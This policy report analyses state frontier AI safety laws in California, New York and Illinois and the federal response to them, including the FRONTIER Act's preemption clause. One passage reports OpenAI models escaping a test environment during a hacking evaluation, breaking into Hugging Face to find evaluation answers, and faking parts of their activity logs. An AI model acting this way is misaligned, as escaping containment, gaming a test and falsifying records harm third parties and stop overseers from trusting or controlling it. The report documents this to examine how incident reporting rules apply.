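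## State laws on frontier AI in California, New York and Illinois

Congress has set neither minimum nor maximum requirements for the most powerful AI models. California, New York and Illinois have each enacted a law on them since September 2025. California succeeded on its second attempt, and New York and Illinois used much of the wording of its law.

### California's two bills

Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047 in 2024. It would have required developers of the most advanced models to assess whether those models could cause mass deaths or cripple public infrastructure. They would also have had to hire outside auditors every year and keep a way to shut a model down, as the news site Mission Local recounts. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the bill would drive engineers and entrepreneurs out of the state, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom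 Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. Eight of California's members of Congress called the bill's concerns "hypothetical" in a letter to Governor Gavin Newsom.

Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, quoted in KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and could give the public "a false sense of security". SB 53, which he signed a year later, also covers only the largest models, but it requires much less of their developers.

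Wiener based SB 53 on a report by experts Newsom had convened after the veto. A California State Assembly committee analysis called the new bill "much narrower than its predecessor". Legislators cut it further before the final vote, removing a requirement for annual independent audits from 2030, according to the bill history in CalMatters' *SB 53* (2025). Winshell's *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (2025) attributes the weakening to tech industry lobbying. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September 2025 and presented it as a blueprint for other states, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*.

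### New York and Illinois

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, three months before Newsom signed SB 53. The bill was stricter than California's law. According to the legislative tracking firm MultiState, it would have prohibited developers from releasing a model they judged to carry an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning 100 serious injuries or $1 billion in damage. The privacy association IAPP reported that the bill set penalties of up to $10 million for a first offence and $30 million for later ones, and would have required developers to review their safety measures every year.

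Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill on 19 December 2025, but only after legislators had agreed to rewrite it. The amendment repealed the original text and replaced much of it with California's, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It removed the ban on releasing dangerous models and cut the maximum penalties by 90%. In her signing memo, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025), Hochul had described the changes as only "certain clarifications". She signed the amendment on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*.

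SB 53 weakened New York's frontier AI law but didn't cause the state to regulate, because the legislature had already voted to do so. In *With the RAISE Act, New York Aligns With California*, a Carnegie Endowment analysis, Phillips-Robins and Singer (2026) note that Hochul never publicly explained the shift. They think she probably saw California's version as less likely to provoke the industry. She might have weakened the bill anyway, but SB 53 gave her a finished text to replace it with.

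Illinois moved fastest. SB 315 had been pending since January 2025 when Senator Mary Edly-Allen filed its first amendment on 11 May 2026. The Senate passed the bill ten days later by 52 votes to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the law as the third state law built on "the same core regulatory template", with one large addition, a duty to hire independent auditors.

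Democrats control the government in all three states, which fits DellaVigna and Kim's finding that laws now spread along party lines. The Illinois vote doesn't fit as well, since Republicans in both chambers co-sponsored the bill and none in the House voted against it. Illinois legislators may also have been reacting to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. In April, according to a later California State Assembly committee paper, the model had found and exploited software flaws that had gone unnoticed for decades. That could have made an AI safety bill easier to pass in any state, with or without California's example.

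### What the three laws require

All three laws apply to *frontier models*, which are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of the duties apply to *large frontier developers*, which are those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the year before. Only a handful of models had passed the computing threshold by July 2026, according to a legal analysis on Mondaq. The analysis cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

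The laws are meant to prevent catastrophic risk, which they define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escapes the control of its developer or user.

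The laws require a large developer to write, publish and follow a *safety framework*, but none of them sets a level of safety that a model must reach. The framework must cover ten subjects, including which capabilities the developer considers dangerous, how it will reduce the risks, and how it protects unreleased models from theft. When the developer releases a new model, it must also publish a summary of its risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must send the state a summary of any assessments of the risks from using its models internally.

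The comparison below is based on the text of the statutes, taken from GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025) for California, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* as amended, and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*. Legal summaries are not always reliable on these points. For instance, JD Supra's *From Transparency to Oversight* lists an audit duty and a July 2027 start date for the RAISE Act, but the amended text has neither.

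| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, but framework and audits from 2028 |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Deadline if death or serious injury is imminent | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Independent audit | No | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
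| New whistleblower protections | Yes | No | Yes |
| Registration and fees for large developers | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
| What a federal standard can replace | Incident reporting | Incident reporting | The whole Act, if the federal standard also requires audits |

Only the state attorney general can sue for the main penalties, so a member of the public who thinks a company has violated its framework can complain but can't sue. California and Illinois also bar their cities and counties from passing rules on the subject.

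### What the drafters copied

New York and Illinois copied California's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word, down to the phrase "including theft by false pretense". They also kept California's list of ten subjects for a developer's framework, in the same order. New York made a small change to the sentence introducing the list, so that a framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" the subjects rather than how it "approaches" them. A vague statement of intent would be harder to defend under that wording.

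Illinois's drafters borrowed from both states. They restored California's word "approaches" and took its whistleblower section, which provides monthly progress updates to an employee who reports a danger anonymously. From New York they took the 72-hour deadline, the scale of penalties, and a registration form that asks for a "tertiary contact". In this case, the shared wording shows that the laws are connected and who copied whom, because the order in which the states finished their texts is known.

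Copying helped Illinois legislators finish in under three weeks. It also meant any mistake in California's text would spread to the other two states, and a mistake was discovered that summer.

### When a federal rule counts as compliance

Each law lets a company meet some of its state duties by following a federal standard. In California, the Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document for this purpose if it is intended to address catastrophic risk and its incident reporting rules are "substantially equivalent to, or stricter than" California's. A company that declares it will follow the federal standard meets California's reporting rule by complying with that standard, and it violates California law if it fails to comply. Even guidance that the federal government could not enforce would therefore become binding under California law for a company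 that opted in.

In California and New York, the clause covers only incident reporting, though Phillips-Robins and Singer describe it more broadly. Under both statutes, a company that follows a federal standard must still publish a safety framework and obey it. New York also requires copies of any incident reports the company sends to federal authorities.

Illinois lets a federal standard stand in for more of its law than the other two states do, but on a stricter condition. The standard can stand in for the entire Act only if it includes independent audits at least roughly as strict as the state's. A federal law without audits would leave Illinois's requirements in place unless Congress also preempted them. The states' clauses don't restrict Congress, which could replace all three laws with something weaker.

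### One version or two

An AI developer, like a carmaker, will follow a strict rule everywhere if that costs less than maintaining a second version of its product. When the rule requires a published document, following it everywhere adds almost no cost. Once a company has posted a safety framework for California, people in Texas can read it too, so the company has no reason to write a second one, however many customers it has elsewhere.

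New York's original bill banned the release of dangerous models, but the ban could have changed releases only in New York. Suppose, with invented figures, that a model would earn $1 billion a year, including $60 million from New York, and its developer decides that it fails New York's test. Withholding the model everywhere else too would lose $940 million in sales, while blocking users located in New York might cost $5 million. The company would block New York and release the model everywhere else, and people outside the state would be no safer.

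A company could instead make the model safe enough to release in New York. It would then probably sell the safer model everywhere, because training and maintaining two versions is so expensive. Whether a release ban changes what is sold elsewhere thus depends on whether the company withholds the model or fixes it.

The effects of Illinois's audits should reach other states about as easily as those of a published framework, because the auditor checks the developer's compliance as a whole and the developer must post the report on its website, with redactions. Incident reports go to a state office and are exempt from public-records laws, so a company's report to California does not inform anyone in Texas. The shortest deadline may still affect the other states, because a company that must report to New York within 72 hours gains little from waiting 15 days to tell California.

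According to the analysis on Mondaq, these laws apply to any developer whose models are available to users in the state, which in practice means every major developer in the world. A developer therefore couldn't avoid them by moving its headquarters.

### What companies changed

Much of what SB 53 requires was already common practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, promised to publish safety frameworks for their most advanced models. In SB 53, California's legislature found that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" such frameworks "as an industry best practice", and New York's legislature copied the finding.

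The law added a standard list of contents for the framework and a penalty for breaking it or making misleading statements about it. But a company can still weaken its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. According to KQED, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, recently found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause development if their models came close to certain danger levels.

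The clearest sign of the laws' influence is OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, released on 27 May 2026, the day the Illinois House voted. According to the analysis on Mondaq, OpenAI designed the framework to match the requirements of all three states, although Illinois's law was not yet signed and New York's was not yet in force. State law evidently affected how OpenAI organised and presented its commitments, but it is harder to tell whether it changed how the company tests or secures its models.

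### The first tests of SB 53

In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 when it released its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI disputed this. The group's founder, Tyler Johnston, told Fortune (2026) that a violation would be "especially embarrassing" because the law only requires a company to adopt a safety plan of its own choosing, describe it honestly and stick to it. The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating.

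A more serious test came in July, when OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI software. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could hack and had switched off the filters that normally stop them. The models were confined to a closed environment, but they reached the internet through a previously unknown flaw in one of its services. They were looking for the answers to the evaluation. Investigators later found that about 700 AI agents had joined the attack and that agents had faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local.

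OpenAI didn't have to report any of this under SB 53. At a hearing on 10 August, an official from the Office of Emergency Services said that the attack "did not meet the threshold". The statute recognises four kinds of critical safety incident:

- someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights, and this results in death or injury
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm
- a developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury
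- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk

Nobody died or was hurt at Hugging Face, so only the deception category could have applied. That category excludes deception during an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and KQED reads this as excluding OpenAI's test. But OpenAI was testing its models' ability to hack, not to deceive, so a regulator could argue that the faked logs should have counted, though California's officials did not take that view.

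New York and Illinois use the same four categories, so the incident would not have been reportable there and their 72-hour deadlines would not have applied. Governor Pritzker signed the Illinois law ten days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. New York can fix the problem more easily than California or Illinois, because the office that administers its law can add reporting requirements by regulation.

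Rob Bonta, California's attorney general, has announced an investigation into the attack. Incident reports under SB 53 are confidential, so the public can't yet see whether any company has filed one. The state must begin publishing anonymous annual summaries of the reports in 2027. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the August hearing, said it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying".

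California has since moved back towards some of what Newsom vetoed in 2024. In September he signed SB 813, which creates a framework for independent audits of AI systems, and AB 1405, which sets up a state register of auditors and standards for their independence (CBS News, *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*). On 18 September he ordered state agencies to develop AI safety regulations (Kuang, *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans*, 2026). Two months later, the state released what it called next steps on mandatory safety standards (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). Newsom leaves office in January, so his successor will decide how much of this takes effect.

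### OpenAI's strategy and Anthropic's

OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but by the following summer it had endorsed Illinois's stricter law and adopted a strategy it calls *reverse federalism*. Lehane (2026), writing for OpenAI in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, says the company would prefer a single federal law, but until there is one, states can pass laws "that mirror one another" and so create a national standard in practice. Congress could then adopt that standard more easily, because several large states would already agree on its contents.

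Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, names three essential elements: a published safety framework with risk assessments, incident reporting, and independent audits. He warns that further additions could lead to "policy creep", with laws that differ from state to state and divert developers' resources from safety. He also wants federal experts, not states, to test models and handle national security risks, because the federal government has the staff and access to classified information.

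Anthropic has instead supported a series of laws, each going further than the last. It endorsed SB 53 while OpenAI was still opposing it, and it helped negotiate the amendments to Illinois's SB 315, according to the trade site Tech Jacks Solutions. This approach lets each state build on the previous state's law. Illinois could require audits because it didn't treat California's law as the finished standard.

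Both companies supported the Illinois law, so the difference between them is fairly small. They would disagree if another state wanted to add a provision that OpenAI considers unnecessary. Under reverse federalism, that state should leave it out to keep the laws aligned. If states are instead meant to keep building on each other's laws, the state should add it, and the others may follow.

These strategies could also affect a future federal law. As in the earlier bargaining example, matching state laws save companies money, so companies would concede less to get a federal law. But a stronger state law need not conflict with other states' laws. A developer can meet Illinois's audit requirement without breaking any California rule, so the audits raise the overall standard without forcing developers to keep two sets of practices.

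OpenAI has not kept strictly to its own list. In August, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to require companies to monitor models for serious incidents during training and testing, and to add stronger cybersecurity rules. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*, quotes Darren Kimura, the head of an AI control company, who thinks such rules could become a "moat" that protects OpenAI from smaller rivals, though he accepts that the safeguards may still be needed. OpenAI made a similar point a year earlier, when it told Newsom that young companies often can't absorb the costs that large ones can. SB 53's $500 million revenue threshold currently exempts small developers from most of the law.

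### Should one state set national policy?

Officials in the Trump White House and analysts at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, object that one state should not make AI policy for the whole country. If companies follow California's law everywhere, people in Texas live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out. Some Democrats also want the federal government to take the lead. Ro Khanna, one of the California members of Congress who opposed SB 1047, said after the Hugging Face attack that he didn't regret his opposition, because federal regulation would be better.

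The objection is a reasonable view about who should decide, but a weak legal argument. In *Ross*, all nine justices refused to strike down state laws merely because they control business elsewhere. Congress can also replace California's law whenever it has the votes. Newsom responds that California is acting "in the absence of federal leadership", as CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* reports, and he has repeatedly called for national rules. The objection is stronger against a rule that would keep a model off the market everywhere, depriving Texans of it, than against a duty to publish a document, which imposes almost nothing on them.

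Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group that wants stronger AI rules, worries that SB 53 is too weak to be the model for a federal law. The Hugging Face case supports this, as do the penalties, since $1 million is only 0.2 per cent of the annual revenue of the smallest company that counts as a large developer. If Congress copied SB 53 and made it a ceiling, no state could require more. Wiener has called the law strong and said he wanted a meaningful bill that Newsom would sign. After the attack, he also said that SB 1047 would have covered it.

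The record up to early 2026 supports Wiener's view of what was politically possible. Newsom vetoed the audits and shutdown requirement in SB 1047, California's legislators took the audits out of SB 53, and Hochul had the release ban removed from the RAISE Act. The remaining provisions were mostly those closest to what the large companies already did, so it is hard to credit the states with changing the industry much. Illinois's audits are the main exception, and they passed with the support of the largest developers.

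Phillips-Robins and Singer point out that neither California's law nor New York's explains what officials should do with the reports they receive. A risk assessment of a frontier model is technical, and a state emergency office may have nobody who can judge its quality. New York has tried to address this by creating a specialist office paid for by developers, and Illinois will also charge developers for its costs. The states can also pass incident reports to the federal government. Outsiders can check the published frameworks, as the Midas Project did, but they rely on what a company chooses to reveal. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI let two research groups investigate, on condition that they didn't examine how well its safeguards had worked. From 2028, Illinois's law will entitle auditors to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what a company has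 published.

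## How Washington has answered the state AI laws

The Trump administration and its allies in Congress first tried to block almost every kind of state AI law. Then in June 2026, a Republican and a Democrat in the House published a draft that would put much of California's SB 53 into federal law and displace the original. Congress has passed neither a ban on state AI laws nor a federal replacement, so the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois still stand.

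### A ban with nothing in its place

In 2025 Republicans put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into that year's budget bill. It would have barred states from enforcing laws that limited or regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except laws that made AI easier to build or use. The legal researcher Bullock (2026) writes in *Congress Should Do Something* that Congress would have replaced the state laws with "essentially nothing". Supporters offered to shorten the ban to five years, but on 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it (Future of Privacy Forum, *Frontier AI Goes Federal*).

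California had not yet enacted SB 53, so the moratorium was aimed at state AI regulation in general. Its breadth helped defeat it, because it threatened laws with very different supporters. The campaign group Public Citizen, quoted in Common Dreams' *Trump Calls for GOP to Ram Through AI Regulation Ban* (2025), credited the defeat to an alliance that included both parties, social conservatives, parents' groups and child protection groups.

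President Trump tried again in November 2025, asking House Republicans to add a ban to the annual defence bill or pass one separately. Congress did neither, and in December he used his existing powers instead.

### Executive Order 14365

An executive order can tell federal officials what to do, but it can't preempt a state law by itself. The order that Trump signed on 11 December 2025, the White House's *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*, therefore gave federal officials a set of tasks:

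- The Attorney General was to create an AI Litigation Task Force, whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws in court.
- The Commerce Department was to list "onerous" state laws. States on the list would lose some money from a federal broadband programme, namely funds not needed for building networks.
- The Federal Communications Commission was to consider a disclosure standard for AI models that would preempt conflicting state laws.
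- The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was to explain when the federal ban on deceptive business practices overrides a state AI law.
- White House advisers were to write a proposal for Congress.

The task force has to persuade a judge. The order lists the argument that state laws regulate business outside the state, but all nine justices rejected that argument in *Ross*. It also lists the argument that existing federal regulations preempt the state laws, but no federal regulation covers the same ground as SB 53. The First Amendment probably offers a better argument against the frontier AI laws. The order directs Commerce to look for laws that unconstitutionally compel companies to disclose information, and most of what California, New York and Illinois require is disclosure.

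The broadband condition would leave a state's law in force but cost the state federal money for keeping it. Congress has used the same method with highway money. A president has less room to do this because Congress sets the programme's terms, and the order applies the condition only "to the maximum extent allowed by Federal law". In March 2026, six Democratic senators introduced a bill to repeal the order so that states would not lose funds, according to Maui Now's *Schatz, colleagues introduce legislation to repeal Trump's AI Moratorium* (2026).

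The White House published its proposal for Congress on 20 March. It called for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which it said could work only if applied uniformly across the country. The proposal has no legal force unless Congress acts on it.

States run by Democrats mostly kept passing AI laws. Governor Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act eight days after the order, and Illinois passed a stricter law the following May. Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, signed a broad AI law that spring although the tech industry had asked him to veto it.

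### The FTC's theory of deception

On 1 July 2026 the FTC (2026) voted 2 to 0 to seek comments on the statement that Trump had ordered. The statement argues that AI companies have led people to expect systems that try to answer accurately, so a company that secretly steers the answers towards some other goal deceives its users, which the FTC Act forbids. It concludes that a state law that forces a company to do this conflicts with federal law and is "impliedly preempted".

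The commission's main example is Colorado's AI Act, under which developers can be liable for discriminatory decisions that customers make with their products. A developer might alter a model's answers to reduce that risk. But the third step is weak, because a company that clearly tells users about the changes can avoid deceiving them and obey both laws. Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption* (2026) suggests that the FTC could rely instead on the obstacle test, arguing that Colorado's law pushes developers into changes that are hard to disclose fully. No court has tested the theory.

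Even a final statement would only describe how the FTC intends to use its existing powers, and a judge would still have to decide whether a state law was preempted. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, told the FTC that the agency "does not have the authority to preempt state law". The theory would hardly affect the frontier AI laws, since they require companies to publish documents and report incidents, not to make models give particular answers.

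By late November, the statement was still a proposal, and neither it nor the task force had led to a court ruling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

### Colorado and Utah retreat

Two states backed down before any court had ruled. One was Colorado, which passed its AI Act in 2024. Trump's order singled out the act as a law that might force models "to produce false results", and Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department both sued. On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement based mainly on giving people notice. The Electronic Privacy Information Center complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements".

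The lawsuits probably added to the pressure to rewrite the act, but they may not have been decisive. The original act was already controversial, and Bullock describes the new one as more business-friendly, which local companies would have wanted with or without a federal lawsuit. The rewrite did not satisfy Washington either. Seven weeks later, the FTC used the revised law as its example of a statute that federal law might preempt.

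The federal role is easier to see in Utah. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative who used to work at Google, proposed a frontier AI law, HB 286, with the same thresholds as California's law. It would have required large developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. Those with popular chatbots that children could use would also have needed a child protection plan. A House committee approved the bill without dissent.

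On 12 February 2026 the White House told the Republican leader of Utah's Senate in a letter that it was "categorically opposed" to a state AI bill and considered it "unfixable". The bill then died in the Senate, as Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports. The letter had no legal force, but it came from the leaders of the party that controlled the legislature.

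This pressure may have kept California's template from reaching a Republican state. DellaVigna and Kim found that laws now spread along party lines, which would lead us to expect a similar result even without a White House letter, but the committee vote suggests that Utah's Republicans had no strong objection of their own. Fiefia has since beaten a sitting state senator in a primary by more than two to one. He plans to reintroduce the bill in 2027, according to Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*.

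### From the Great American AI Act to the FRONTIER Act

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican who had supported the 2025 moratorium, spent months looking for a Democrat who would support a bill that preempted state AI laws. Lori Trahan of Massachusetts eventually agreed in exchange for binding safety rules. On 4 June 2026 they published a 269-page discussion draft of the bill, the Great American AI Act.

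Two trade groups, the Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council, supported the draft. Consumer groups and the AFL-CIO, the largest federation of American unions, criticised it for preempting state laws. The Democrats who lead a House commission on AI said the draft "cannot serve as the basis for productive dialogue", according to *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Hendrix, 2026).

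The draft also covered schools, cybersecurity and job statistics, so as a single bill it would have gone to as many as eight House committees. Its sponsors broke it up. Eleven bills cleared the House Science Committee in July (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The rules for frontier models went into a separate bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July as H.R. 9925.

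The June draft and the July bill differ on several points. The table compares both with the three state laws. Its entries for the bill come from the bill's text, and those for the draft come from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* and the Future of Privacy Forum's analysis.

| | State laws | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large developer | Over $500 million in revenue in a year | Over $500 million in revenue | Over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years |
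| Safety framework | Ten subjects, no minimum standard in the statutes | Similar subjects; Commerce may set a minimum quality | Nine subjects; Commerce must set minimum requirements |
| Outside audit | Illinois only, every year | Licensed auditor, every six months | Every year; the very largest developers also need a licensed assessor, who reports at least every six months |
| Incident report | 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York and Illinois | 15 days | 72 hours |
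| Is loss of control reportable if nobody is hurt? | No | Yes | Yes |
| Is a model's deception of its developer reportable? | Yes, in some cases | No | Yes, in some cases |
| Registration | New York and Illinois | No | Every year |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million, rising to $3 million for repeat violations in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation per day | $1 million per violation per day |

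All of them use the same computing threshold for a frontier model. The new federal test for a large developer also covers companies that spend heavily before they earn much. A laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $3 billion in AI spending over three years would avoid most of the state duties but not the federal ones. A company with $600 million in annual revenue and $900 million in AI spending over three years would count as large under state law only. Officials could raise the federal thresholds by regulation but could not lower them.

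The state laws let each company decide how much to put in its safety framework. Bullock's example is xAI, which meets California's requirements with a brief, general description of its safety practices. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to set minimum requirements, which would make a framework like xAI's harder to defend.

Under the bill, every large developer would need a compliance audit like the one Illinois requires. A *very large* developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need a federally licensed assessor to judge whether its precautions were good enough for the expected benefits of its models to outweigh their catastrophic risks. No state law contains a test like this. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation objects that the bill still leaves this cost-benefit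 analysis to companies when they decide whether to release a dangerous model.

The bill's wider definition of an incident would probably have covered the July attack on Hugging Face, which California's definition did not cover. The bill doesn't define "loss of control", but the attack seems to qualify.

Analysts disagree about whether the federal penalties are tougher than the state ones. A violation lasting 30 days could cost $30 million under either federal text, and IAPP's *A view from DC* treats this as a vast increase over the state limits. The Future of Privacy Forum thinks the federal penalties may be weaker in some cases, because the state laws don't clearly limit a continuing violation to one penalty a day.

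### Evidence of copying

Bullock found that the June draft took some of its transparency rules "almost verbatim" from SB 53. The July bill's definition of catastrophic risk keeps California's odd phrase about theft "by false pretense". The bill also contains language from the later state laws. Developers must register a "tertiary" contact, as in New York and Illinois, and the auditor must have "demonstrated competence to perform the audit", which is Illinois's wording.

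Between June and July, the federal bill moved away from California's version and towards those of New York and Illinois. The reporting deadline fell from 15 days to 72 hours, and the bill gained registration, an Illinois-style yearly audit and the category of deception. Illinois's legislature had passed its law only eight days before the sponsors released their draft, which may be why the draft took so little from it. By adding to California's rules, Illinois gave Congress a stricter text to borrow from.

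Companies had already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so federal drafters could have thought of requiring them without help from the states. But company practice doesn't explain a tertiary contact or the phrase about false pretense. For these two provisions, the evidence of state influence is about as strong as textual evidence can be.

### Did more capable models cause the federal response?

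Copied wording doesn't explain why Congress took up the subject when it did. In April 2026, two months before the draft, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability. According to Bullock, the White House had spent months dismissing national security risks from AI and dealing with the issue mainly by trying to preempt state laws. After the Mythos announcement, White House officials began talking about safety and even considered requiring licences for frontier models. SB 53 had been in force since January without having that effect on them.

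Trahan also wrote that Mythos had persuaded her to support the draft. Obernolte had wanted preemption well before the model appeared, and without state laws there would have been little to preempt. So Obernolte seems to have sponsored the bill because of state regulation, and Trahan because of what AI could now do.

Two measures from June drew on federal powers and had little in common with state law, as one would expect if the new capabilities alone had driven the federal response. Trump signed an order creating a voluntary programme in which the National Security Agency leads tests of models' hacking abilities before release. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5, which in practice forced the company to withdraw the model from the public. California's law does not provide for government testing before release, and no state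 controls exports.

The FRONTIER Act would also let the Secretary of Commerce suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90 days, with renewals if the secretary made a new finding each time. Breaking an order could cost a company $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. The nearest state equivalent was the release ban that Hochul had removed from the RAISE Act.

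The summary of the June draft lists no emergency powers. They appeared in the July bill, after the Fable episode. The bill also makes them the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The export controls are therefore a more likely source for these provisions than any state law.

Incidents in which AI agents left their test environments kept Congress interested, as the trade association IAPP reported in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. But these incidents explain less of the bill's wording. Six weeks before Hugging Face disclosed its break-in, the draft already covered incidents in which nobody was hurt. The deception category was added to the federal text only in July, but it had been in SB 53 since 2025.

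The capability events thus better explain the timing of the federal response and its national security measures, while the state laws better explain its rules on frameworks, audits and incident reports. A few ideas came from both. For example, after an Anthropic researcher resigned in the autumn, Representative Ted Lieu renewed his call for a federal "kill switch" requirement like the one California's legislature had passed in SB 1047 two years earlier.

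### Two preemption clauses

The June draft would have blocked, for three years, any state law "specifically regulating" the development of AI models. Rep. Lori Trahan's office said the draft would "federalize" the three frontier laws, making their main protections federal while still letting state attorneys general enforce them. The draft would also have preempted California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data, and part of a California law on labelling AI content, according to the office's *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026).

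Bullock expected courts to read the clause more broadly than its sponsors did. In *Harris*, the Supreme Court looked at the practical effect of a California law that regulated slaughterhouses by banning the sale of certain meat. By the same reasoning, a state rule on how companies offer a chatbot might be preempted if they could obey it only by retraining the model. Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly have preempted a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material, and the draft had no child safety rules to replace it. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze.

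Section 9(b) of the FRONTIER Act is narrower in subject but has no end date. It bars states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosure about catastrophic risk. States could still protect children, apply their general laws to AI companies and regulate businesses that only use AI. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, July 2026) names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as the targets. California's and Illinois's whistleblower protections would probably survive, because the section doesn't mention them.

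This is close to what Bullock had called a reasonable compromise, in which federal rules on a subject replace only state rules on that subject, but the bill is drafted more loosely in at least two places. It doesn't explain what makes an obligation "new", so a company and a state could disagree about laws already in force. The ban on state incident reporting also covers all "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", not only catastrophic ones, so it could stop a state from requiring a medical AI developer to report injuries to patients, even though no federal report would replace the state one. Americans for Responsible Innovation has warned that courts might apply the section to laws protecting patients and consumers.

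The group also objects to the timing. Section 9(b) would take effect immediately, but developers would have a year to publish a federal framework and arrange their first yearly audit, and the licensed assessors would come later still. Companies could spend a year with neither a state nor a federal duty to keep a safety framework. Congress left a similar but longer gap when it overrode Vermont's food-labeling law.

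### A ceiling or a floor

On 19 November Trahan published an outline that would make section 9(b) a floor, so state laws more protective than the federal act would survive. Trahan has not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026).

It could be difficult to decide which laws are "more protective". California's 15-day deadline for incident reports is weaker than the federal deadline of 72 hours, while Illinois's maximum penalty for a repeat violation is higher than the federal penalty for one day. If a court compared whole statutes, a weak state clause could survive because another clause in the same statute was strong. If it compared them clause by clause, companies might have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules.

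The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a tech trade group, has made the fullest case for a single national standard. Its chief executive, Matt Schruers, points to state online safety laws that require companies to verify users' ages while limiting the personal information they may collect to do so. He believes such conflicts are hardest on small companies and may drive some services out of a state.

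CCIA's chief economist estimated in November 2025 that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. About $561 billion of that, or 94 per cent, would be extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much AI raises productivity. It covers all state AI legislation, which in 2025 meant 1,134 bills and 131 new laws.

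That makes it poor evidence for preempting three closely matched frontier AI laws that apply to a few very large companies. Those companies face little duplication now, so their worry about a federal floor is more likely to be that each state could later add its own requirements.

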